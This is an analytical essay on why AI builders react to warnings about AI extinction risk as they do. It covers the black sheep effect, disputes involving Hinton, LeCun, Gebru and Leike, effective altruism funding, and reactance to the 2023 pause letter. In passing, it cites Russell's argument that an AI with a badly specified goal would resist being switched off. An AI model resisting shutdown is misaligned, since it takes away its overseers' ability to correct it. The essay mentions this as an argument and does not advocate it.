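More recent evidence suggests that support for a group's rules, rather than loyalty to the group, explains why members judge rule-breakers harshly. For *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026) had 258 New Zealand students read about compatriots who followed or broke pandemic rules, for example by going to work while sick. On nine-point scales, the students rated rule-followers 6.70 on average and rule-breakers 4.37. Once other differences between students were taken into account, their support for the rules modestly explained this gap, but how strongly they identified with New Zealand did not. A second study found that judgements depended on what people thought others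 ought to do, not on what they thought others actually did. This suggests that Hinton's harshest critics would be researchers who think scientists ought not to make claims they cannot test, regardless of how proud those researchers are of their field. But the first study included no foreign rule-breakers, so it also lacked the comparison that defines the effect.

People may judge a deviant from their own group more harshly without punishing him more. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, had 49 students play a game in which the winner of each round blasted the loser with noise. The experimenter warned them not to use the three loudest settings, but one computer-simulated opponent ignored the warning. Students rated this opponent worse when they thought he studied their own subject (7.7 against 6.8, where higher is worse), yet they did not give him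 more noise (5.25 against 5.50 on a scale from 0 to 10). Rullo and colleagues had expected this, because retaliating in kind would have meant breaking the rule too. The evidence on punishment is mixed, though. An article on robots, *The black sheep effect*, cites a bargaining experiment in which people punished unfairness more severely when it came from their own group.

### When insiders gain and when they lose

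These results seem to contradict the experiments in which people took criticism better from a member of their group. In *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Ma (2019) tried to work out when each effect prevails.

Hornsey and his colleagues, who discovered the insider's advantage, had suggested that critics differ from other deviants because they threaten the group but also give it a chance to improve, whereas an unlikable compatriot has nothing to offer. Ma doubted that the two were so different, because criticising one's own group can itself be deviant. She proposed that the insider's advantage and the black sheep effect both operate, and that which is stronger depends on the circumstances.

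The most important circumstance in Ma's model is the audience. She predicted how far criticism would threaten members' "collective face", the image outsiders have of them because of their group.

| | Only group members hear it | Outsiders hear it too |
|---|---|---|
| Critic from inside the group | Lowest threat | Highest threat |
| Critic from outside the group | Second lowest | Second highest |

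According to Ma, an insider who criticises the group in public damages it in two ways, because outsiders learn something bad about the group and also see one of its members openly opposing it. A 2005 study by Elder, Sutton and Douglas had already found that insiders kept their advantage over outside critics only when they spoke in private. Ma predicted that a public audience could reverse that advantage. She also expected members to suspect an insider of malice if the criticism was inaccurate as well as public. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of an extinction forecast, so researchers who think one is wrong could easily suspect malice in a colleague who makes it publicly.

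Ma tested the model with 457 people, using criticisms of the United States. She reports finding no effect of the critic's group membership, and in her discussion she stresses the audience and the message instead. The reversal she predicted is therefore plausible but has no experimental support.

Loyalty and seniority can also help or hurt a critic. Ma cites a 2010 study by Pinto and colleagues in which people gave their worst ratings to established members with deviant opinions and were more lenient toward newcomers and outsiders. Participants thought established members had the most influence on the group's image. But in the 2007 study that Liang and colleagues describe, long service helped critics because it reassured people that the critics were attached to the group. A long career seems to make colleagues more confident that a critic means well, but also to make them judge him more harshly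 if they decide he doesn't. If so, Hinton, after fifty years in the field, had more to gain or lose from his reputation than Coxon did.

How colleagues receive a critic also depends heavily on whether they think the critic has broken a rule or only stated an unwelcome fact. Scientists expect one another to find fault with published work, so a researcher who reports that a safety test fails is doing what colleagues expect. Someone who leaks confidential documents to prove the same point breaks a rule of employment. Predicting extinction is harder to classify, because some researchers will see it as an unwelcome finding and others as a breach of the rule that claims need evidence.

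### What an outsider comparison would be

A hostile reaction to an insider does not by itself show a black sheep effect, because an outsider might have received a worse one. *Ingroup Favoritism Versus Black Sheep Effects in Observations of Informal Conversations* (1998) adds that a strict test must vary the group membership of both the judges and the person being judged.

To show a black sheep effect, AI builders would have to rate a warning lower when it comes from Hinton, a fellow insider, than when it comes from Bostrom, and the gap would have to be larger than among the public. If builders and the public both rated the same warning 4 out of 7 under Hinton's name and 5 under Bostrom's, the builders' shared membership with Hinton could not explain the difference. A full test would also need a message that builders welcome, since the original effect included extra liking for good members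 of one's own group.

Public disputes are a poor substitute for such an experiment, but some include an outsider who said something similar at about the same time.

### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

LeCun's disagreement with his fellow Turing laureates is partly substantive. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, which, if true, makes the danger more remote. His older remark about testosterone and the desire for power is a weaker reply, because Russell's argument does not depend on such a desire.

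LeCun has also commented on the people giving the warnings. A video script by jai, written to rebut him, quotes him as calling those who warn of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers" and as claiming that those terrified of general AI are "rarely the people who actually build AI models".

The second remark resembles symbolic exclusion because it places the fear outside the profession. The word "rarely" allows for exceptions such as Hinton and Bengio, but they are awkward ones because those models rest on their research. As jai points out, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had also voiced concern. Still, LeCun was making a factual claim, and he may have been right about terror. The median estimate of 5 per cent in AI Impacts' surveys suggests serious worry, but hardly terror.

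In October 2023 LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing massive corporate lobbying. He told the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He accused his fellow laureates of helping a bad cause, which was milder than accusing the executives of serving themselves.

Yudkowsky is the obvious outsider to compare with Hinton and Bengio. In an April 2023 Twitter exchange, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed, LeCun told him that people were becoming clinically depressed from reading him and that others might become violent. LeCun was much harsher there than he was about Hinton and Bengio that October, the opposite of what the black sheep effect predicts. However, Yudkowsky had made more extreme claims about what AI builders were doing, which could explain the harsher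 response. LeCun had also known Hinton and Bengio for decades and had once worked under Hinton, so friendship could explain his restraint toward them.

No employer punished anyone in this dispute, but commercial interests may still have played a part. LeCun's opinion suited his employer, Meta, which released its models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so. That doesn't show he held the opinion for that reason.

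It is also unclear who the deviant was. LeCun was in the minority among the three laureates, and jai accused him of "misrepresenting the field". Predicting whom a group will reject requires knowing its norm, and by 2023 machine learning researchers had no settled view on extinction.

Disagreement among insiders can also stay civil. Gomez complained of fearmongering, but TRT World reports that Hinton had no plans to withdraw his investment in Gomez's company.

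### Gebru, Mitchell and Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team. They warned about current and near-term harms from language models, not about extinction. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of these models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential documents outside the company.

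Google did give a substantive objection. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work. Readers can check that against the paper, although missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper rather than withdraw it. Both exits were decisions by an employer with a commercial interest in the technology Gebru was criticising, so they are little evidence of how AI researchers in general felt about either woman. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest in Gebru's support, whereas the black sheep effect would have led them to distance themselves from her. The signatories were a small share of Google's workforce, though, and colleagues who disapproved of her had less reason to sign anything.

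Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the same paper, which makes her an unusually close outside comparison for Gebru. Bender kept her job, but Google had no power to dismiss her, so the difference reflects Google's power as Gebru's employer and may not reflect how fellow researchers felt about her. A better test would be whether Google's researchers spoke more harshly of Gebru than of Bender, but nobody seems to have collected that evidence.

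Mitchell criticised another insider, Hinton, when he left Google in 2023. She told reporters she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there, especially after Gebru's removal, TRT World reports. She said it was "a privilege" for him to pass over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography in order to "worry about something farther off". Her complaint is partly about his conduct and partly about which dangers deserve attention first. Hinton replied to the second part when he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than his own. Neither part of her complaint bears on whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

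The complaint about Hinton's silence is the closest match for Marques's third experiment among the reactions in these three episodes, because it applies a rule that binds only insiders. Nobody could blame Bostrom for failing to defend a colleague at Google. But that leaves no natural outsider case to compare it with, and the complaint also has a simpler explanation. Hinton had influence at Google that he could have used, and it is reasonable to expect more of someone who can help.

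### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He was publicly accusing his own company, the situation in which Ma expected insiders to fare worst. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly thanked him and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Such a reply is partly public relations, so it is weak evidence of what Leike's colleagues thought.

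Leike joined Anthropic later that month. People may be especially hard on someone who joins a competitor, since *The black sheep effect* also cites an experiment in which people rated teammates who defected to a rival significantly worse than defectors from another team. Altman replied before Leike announced his new job, so his reply is not evidence of whether joining a rival reduced goodwill toward Leike.

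Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former employees from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

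OpenAI put these terms to departing employees whether or not they had a complaint, so the terms were a legal precaution rather than a sign of hostility towards dissenters or a reaction to a particular warning. But they did affect which warnings the public heard. Employees with mild concerns had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, while someone as worried as Kokotajlo might speak anyway. The people who spoke up may therefore have been more alarmed than the typical employee. Kokotajlo's warning was also testimony against interest more fully than Hinton's was, because he expected it to cost him a great deal of money.

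In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against staff who go public when other channels have failed. Six signatories withheld their names, which suggests that they feared a reaction, but it is unclear whether from employers or colleagues. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

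Testing for the black sheep effect at OpenAI would mean comparing how staff reacted to Leike's criticism with how they would react to the same criticism under an outside academic's name. The false attribution would be hard to make convincing, because no outsider could have written the same thing from experience.

The letter's signatories wanted employees to be able to raise concerns confidentially before going public. If Elder, Sutton and Douglas's result carries over to companies, confidentiality would also help insiders get a better hearing, because the advantage insiders had as critics held only when they spoke in private. But the signatories also wanted regulators to hear the concerns, and regulators are an outside audience to an AI company's staff.

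## Effective altruism and guilt by association

Even an insider's warning can lose credibility through guilt by association, when people discount a claim because of who agrees with it, who funds it, or which people or movement the person making it is linked to. In disputes about AI, the link is usually to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time.

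### The movement and its money

The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

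Some effective altruists became longtermists, who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Extinction would end all present lives and prevent all future ones, so longtermists think even a small chance of it matters enormously. This made them receptive to the danger from AI that Yudkowsky had been describing since the 2000s.

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which provided much of the money for AI safety. According to *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), Open Philanthropy's grants went to Russell's centre at Berkeley, to technology fellows in the US Senate, and to the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) notes that Open Philanthropy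 also gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (ABC Color, 2026) adds that donors from the movement helped finance the start of Anthropic. The movement's money therefore supported both people who warned about AI and companies that built it.

AI is only one of the movement's causes. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI.

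### From FTX to the OpenAI board

Until late 2022, effective altruism's best-known supporter was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, then collapsed, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had also been an early investor in Anthropic. Critics still bring up the investment, as in Strom's (2026) headline, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*.

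Some critics concluded from the fraud that a philosophy of maximising good outcomes can excuse bad means. Someone who reasoned that way might exaggerate a danger to make people act, which would be a reason to distrust claims that rest on that person's word. But one person's fraud is weak evidence about the honesty of everyone else in the movement.

In November 2023 Brownell traced the funding behind that year's two open letters, the call for a six-month pause and the statement on extinction. She described them as part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to persuade lawmakers and the public. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told her that the abundant funding had probably influenced junior academics moving into the field. Amir Hajian, a vice-president at the Toronto company Arteria AI, suspected that large companies supported the warnings because strict rules would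 keep out smaller competitors.

Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, had signed the pause letter because he worried about problems such as job losses. In May 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised that letter, emailed him about the extinction statement under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". He declined despite the famous names, because he thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little scientific basis and found the statement's comparison with pandemics manipulative. Guilt by association cannot explain his refusal, since he did not know that Open Philanthropy had funded the organisations behind the letter and the statement.

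Richard Sutton, another pioneer of the field, declined Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. He had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and found their scenarios implausible. "I do not see an argument," he told Brownell, accusing the campaigners of manipulating people through fear. The accusation concerns their motives, but Sutton made it after reading their books. He was also "extremely disappointed" in Hinton and Bengio, despite their standing.

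That same month OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back within days. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to organisations close to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for a decision that he said could have delayed the technology's benefits. Aidan Gomez of Cohere also criticised the philosophy that week.

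The crisis gave builders a real grievance, because a few directors had thrown a leading AI company into turmoil. It may be evidence of how people with such views use power, but not of what a superintelligent machine would do. It also can't have caused Gomez's doubts about extinction, since he had been complaining of fearmongering months earlier.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism with six other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these look forward to people using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics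 movement. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps those responsible avoid accountability.

Officials who attack effective altruism usually want AI companies to move faster, but the TESCREAL critique also applies to those companies. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same origins. A builder who uses the critique to dismiss Bostrom would have to explain why it does not also discredit their own project.

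An idea's history is a poor guide to whether it is true. If some of the first people to imagine superintelligence held eugenic views, that is a reason to examine which lives their plans value and who would benefit, but it is not evidence about whether a machine with a badly specified goal would resist being switched off. In January 2023, Torres publicised a racist email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised and called the email disgusting, though he did not explicitly disavow the idea that some racial groups are less intelligent than others. Readers may reasonably think less of him, but the email has no bearing on his argument about paper clips.

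Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on their historical one. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of a system meant to do everything. Following that advice would stop AGI development, which is more than many effective altruists ask for.

### Officials and executives in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby was angry about losing influence, according to Fortune (2025). The following month David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and had found that a small circle of donors gave more than $1 billion for work on existential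 risk. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The poll doesn't show that donors created the distrust, because the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs. If the donors had created public fear, more of it would probably be about extinction, the danger they paid to publicise.

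The attacks multiplied in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and calls from company leaders to slow down. The attacks described here do not rebut anything Amodei has said about AI. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". One of Trump's political advisers wrote a memo that circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the adviser named Amodei as a builder of the effective altruism network and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. The adviser also brought up veganism, abortion and Bankman-Fried, but did not directly tie Amodei to the first two.

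Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In both, he wrote, a small group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrict everyone else. This is a serious objection to letting a small group decide how fast AI develops. But the group could be right about the danger, and an elected government, rather than the group, could act on its warning.

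It is unclear whether these attacks changed anyone's mind. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The poll covered the general public, and AI builders may have reacted differently.

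Leaders at Anthropic seem to regard the effective altruism label as a liability. Amodei insists he is not a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, although she is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic. Their denials may be sincere, since people can share friends and funders with a movement without accepting its philosophy.

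### Experiments on attacks against the speaker

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on the scientist's evidence. They ran the experiment twice in the United States, first with 439 students and then with 199 other adults. Participants read short claims attributed to named researchers, for example that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure so that few participants would already have an opinion about them.

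Participants saw six of these claims alone and six followed by a sentence of criticism, with a different kind of criticism each time. They rated their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table gives the average loss of support, in points on that scale, relative to the same claim alone.

| What participants learned | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
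| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

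A conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as a flaw in the study did, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than a purely personal attack. The first four criticisms had moderate effects (d between 0.39 and 0.65) that were not statistically different from one another. The two attacks on competence had no clear effect.

These participants may have been reasoning well. They had only a scientist's word and no data to inspect, and a scientist who has taken the manufacturer's money for years is a less reliable source. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how people treat testimony than to how they treat an argument they can check.

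Whether AI builders would react the same way is also uncertain. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as much more important to credibility than the source of funding. But these ratings were self-reported, and people do not always know what sways them.

The conflict of interest was direct, for example eight years of paid consulting for the company that made the powder, and none of the attacks concerned a scientist's friends, politics or movement. Belonging to the same movement as Bankman-Fried is a much looser connection. It might matter less to readers, or more if they already disliked the movement. An experimenter could test this by giving AI researchers the same warning with different notes about its author, each mentioning a grant from Open Philanthropy, membership of the movement or shares in an AI company.

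### What shared funding can show

*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes a hypothesis that a personal attack looks reasonable when it imitates a fair challenge to someone's authority. Asking who paid for a warning is a fair challenge when the audience has to take the speaker's word, but it is a distraction when they can check the argument themselves.

Shared funding can show that several warnings are not independent. Suppose one foundation funds five institutes that all predict catastrophe. The foundation may have persuaded them, or it may have picked them because they already agreed with it. Either way, their five reports are weaker evidence than five independent judgements.

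Funders' choices can make fear of extinction look more common than it is, even if every grantee is honest. If funders give plenty of money to research on extinction risk and little to research that casts doubt on it, papers about extinction will accumulate without anyone having changed their mind. Cho's remark about junior academics suggests that this could happen. Surveys such as the one by O'Donovan and colleagues are therefore a better guide to how common the fear is than the number of institutes devoted to it.

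The timing of funding can show whether it could have produced an opinion. Fortune's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio believes he's found a technical fix* lists Coefficient Giving and the Gates Foundation among the backers of LawZero, which Bengio founded two years after signing the pause letter. Their support came too late to explain why he became worried, though it could make changing his mind more awkward.

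Bengio told Brownell in 2023 that he did not identify as an effective altruist and was not affiliated with the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety. He did not directly address whether the movement had influenced him. A determined critic could still find a connection, because he had read Russell's *Human Compatible* and Russell's centre takes money from Open Philanthropy, but by that standard almost anyone who had read about AI risk would be connected to the movement.

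Brownell said that Open Philanthropy had funded the organisations behind both 2023 letters. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. If so, the grants are weak evidence that the letters were connected. The institute's email to Brena is stronger evidence, because it shows one organisation recruiting signatories for the other's statement. Aguirre acknowledged this, explaining that the two organisations shared a goal.

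Facts about funding cannot show that an argument is invalid. The truth of Russell's point about self-preservation doesn't depend on whether Moskovitz, a government or nobody pays for his research. Adelstein similarly told Roytburg that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. The idea also predates its funders, as Singer notes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was already warning about the risk in the 1950s.

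### The critics' own interests

Many critics of the warnings have money at stake too. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, Gomez runs a company that sells language models, and Sacks has a venture capital firm. Curi and Caputo quote an anonymous technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company and called effective altruists' statements about AI safety "bullshit". Jensen Huang, who is trying to promote a more positive message about AI, sells the chips it runs on.

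The same tests apply to the critics. If several investors say the danger is exaggerated, they are not fully independent witnesses, because all of them profit when AI grows quickly. They may also be a self-selected group, since people who think AI could kill everyone are less likely to invest in speeding it up. But none of this makes the critics wrong. Hajian works for a small company that would find safety rules expensive, but such rules may well favour large companies, and an economist could test that without knowing where he works.

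Anthropic's interests are harder to determine. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to bring the movement billions of dollars. If that is right, effective altruists would lose money from a slowdown in AI, so calling for one goes partly against their own financial interest. On Hajian's theory, however, established companies gain from the strict rules that such warnings encourage.

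The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who himself fears extinction from AI, rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he argues that companies using fear to sell their products would not discourage their employees from talking about it. But a company could benefit from its chief executive's carefully worded warnings while preferring that its engineers keep quiet.

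## Calls to pause AI and psychological reactance

AI researchers can accept that extinction is possible and keep working, as many of the academics Hobbhahn met did. A call for a pause is harder to accept because it is a demand to stop. People often resist even good advice when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose, a response the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966 and called psychological reactance. If it affects AI builders, some of their hostility to outsiders such as Yudkowsky may have been a response to what the outsiders demanded rather than to who they were.

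### From a threatened freedom to an attack on the speaker

Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, sets out Brehm's theory in four steps. A person believes they are free to do something and able to do it. Something then makes that freedom harder to use, or removes it. The person becomes motivated to get it back, especially if it matters a lot to them. Finally, they try to restore it, directly or indirectly.

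Direct restoration means doing the forbidden thing. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which underage American college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. The equivalent for an AI company would be to train a larger model because someone had asked it not to.

Indirect restoration takes several forms. Someone told not to binge drink may come to like drinking more, spend time with people who binge drink, deny that it is a serious problem, or think less of whoever gave the warning, which is called source derogation. Denial matters for AI too, since a builder who resents a proposed pause could come to believe that the danger is smaller than he once thought, and sincerely argue so.

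The theory also implies that a call for a pause should directly provoke reactance only in people whose own freedom it threatens. In March 2023 an engineer at OpenAI could expect to help train the successor to GPT-4, but a doctoral student with one graphics card had no such freedom to lose. The student might still react on the engineer's behalf. Rosenberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded to threats to someone else's freedom, though more slowly than to threats to their own.

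Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, try to explain why forbidden things become attractive. They propose that when an action harms one of a person's goals, that harm makes it seem a better way to achieve another. For example, ice cream seems more enjoyable when it is bad for a diet. They mention a pilot study in which people learned about the bad consequences of something harmful they did. Those who were loosely committed to their goal became less willing to continue, and those who were highly committed became more willing. A single pilot study is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds for AI, a frightening warning might put off a student who is considering a job at OpenAI and make someone who has spent ten years building these systems more determined to continue.

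### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades psychologists inferred it from its supposed effects. Reynolds-Tylus notes that it became too common to blame reactance whenever a message failed. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI builders, who may reject a pause because they feel controlled or because they think it is a bad idea.

In 2005, Dillard and Shen tested four ways of measuring reactance: as anger alone, as negative thoughts alone, as both with separate effects, and as both so intertwined that their effects could not be separated. They used messages about flossing and students' drinking that varied in how much they threatened the reader's freedom. The intertwined model fitted the data best on both topics, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants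 also found that this model fitted best.

In Dillard and Shen's method, researchers ask participants how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. Participants also list their thoughts while reading it, and research assistants count the negative ones. Because people can be annoyed by a message for other reasons, such as bad grammar, researchers separately ask whether participants felt that their freedom was under threat. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* reproduces these questions, which include whether the message tried to "manipulate" or "pressure" the reader.

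A sound objection counts as a negative thought on this measure, just as an insult does. Objections to a pause are therefore poor evidence of reactance unless the person raising them also felt threatened and angry.

A newer meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), covers 33 studies. Messages with more threatening language produced more reactance than milder ones (r = 0.20, or a d of about 0.41). Anger and negative thoughts were associated with less persuasion (r = −0.23 and −0.18). These effects are fairly small. People who already disagree with a message may also be angrier to hear it, so the correlations with persuasion don't show which came first.

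Most of this research concerns health advice, and many of the participants were students, so applying it to AI builders is an inference. An experiment could test it by sending some machine learning researchers a real petition and others a version with its commands reworded as suggestions. By the formula for the name-swap experiment, detecting a d of 0.41 would take about 94 readers per version, or roughly 1,900 invitations if one researcher in ten replied.

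### Commands and the people who give them

The best-established cause of reactance is controlling language, such as "you must" or "it is impossible to deny". Milder messages use words like "perhaps" and "consider". How forceful phrases combine seems to matter more than how many there are. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* reports that counting them did not predict how strongly people reacted. The 2025 meta-analysis found no clear difference between messages that stressed gains and those that stressed losses. This suggests a speaker can describe a disaster without provoking reactance if they let listeners decide what to do about it.

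Campaigners can't simply remove the commands, because a petition has to state what they want. Reynolds-Tylus describes the same problem in health campaigns, where explicit advice is easier to understand but also more threatening. One remedy is to offer a choice. Readers of skin cancer messages felt less threatened when they could choose between sunscreen and protective clothing than when they had only one option.

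Rosenberg and colleagues report that people find a speaker more threatening if the speaker is powerful, expert or authoritative, and less threatening if the speaker resembles them. For AI builders these two tendencies conflict, because Bengio has far more authority than Yudkowsky but also resembles the builders more.

Graupmann and colleagues (2012) compared demands from inside and outside a group in *Reactance, the self, and its group*. Taiwanese students showed reactance when an outside group restricted their choice but not when their own group did. Among Austrian students, those who defined themselves through their relationships reacted more to outsiders, while those who saw themselves as independent reacted more to their own group. In a third study, people prompted to think of themselves as independent again showed more reactance to their own group.

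If AI researchers prize their independence, they might resent a demand from a colleague more than one from a philosopher. This would apply to the calls for restraint that company employees and Amodei made in 2026. Nobody knows whether AI researchers are more like the independent Austrians or the Taiwanese students.

The listener's politics can also matter. According to the American Marketing Association's *Surprise When Regulations Backfire Because of Politics* (2021), American conservatives were more likely to act against a warning label when it came from a government agency, and liberals were not. A call for the state to stop AI companies might therefore provoke a libertarian engineer more than a call for the companies to stop voluntarily.

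An outsider's low standing may matter more at the last step, when people restore their freedom. A builder who feels pushed around can dismiss Yudkowsky as unqualified more easily than Bengio. This would fit the personal attacks on outside critics in the experiments by Thürmer and colleagues.

### The six-month pause

In its March 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they did not agree quickly, the institute said, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would oversee.

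Parts of the letter were quite controlling. The institute wrote that decisions about building minds that might replace people "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which denies builders the right to decide. But it also said it did not want to halt AI development in general, and suggested other work, such as making existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret. Schumpe and Leander recommend offering such alternatives, because people are less attached to a forbidden action when something else serves the same purpose.

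The demand came from insiders as well as outsiders. Bengio, Russell and three DeepMind researchers were among the signatories, according to The Decoder. Fortune also lists Elon Musk and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Signing did not always mean being willing to stop, since Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

LeCun and Ng gave the fullest reply in an online conversation in April, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6 Month Pause*. Ng followed it a week later with a column, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*.

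| Reply | Who made it | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| A pause would delay valuable uses in education and healthcare | Ng | Argument about lost benefits |
| Laboratories and countries are competing, so a pause is not practical | Ng | Argument about feasibility |
| Six months would make little difference on a journey of decades | Ng | Argument about usefulness |
| Nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist | LeCun | Argument about timing |
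| Governments should regulate products but not research | LeCun | Argument about policy, and a claim to freedom |
| The call is "a new wave of obscurantism" | LeCun | Criticism of the signatories' outlook |
| The proposal is "a wake-up call" to AI optimists | Ng | Call to rally, possibly a sign of reactance |

Most of these arguments can be assessed without knowing who made them. Other people made some of the same points without having the same freedom to defend. Hinton, who was leaving Google, also thought a pause was impossible because of China. Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author, had no large model to train, and Ng thanked her for showing how the letter added to hype about AI.

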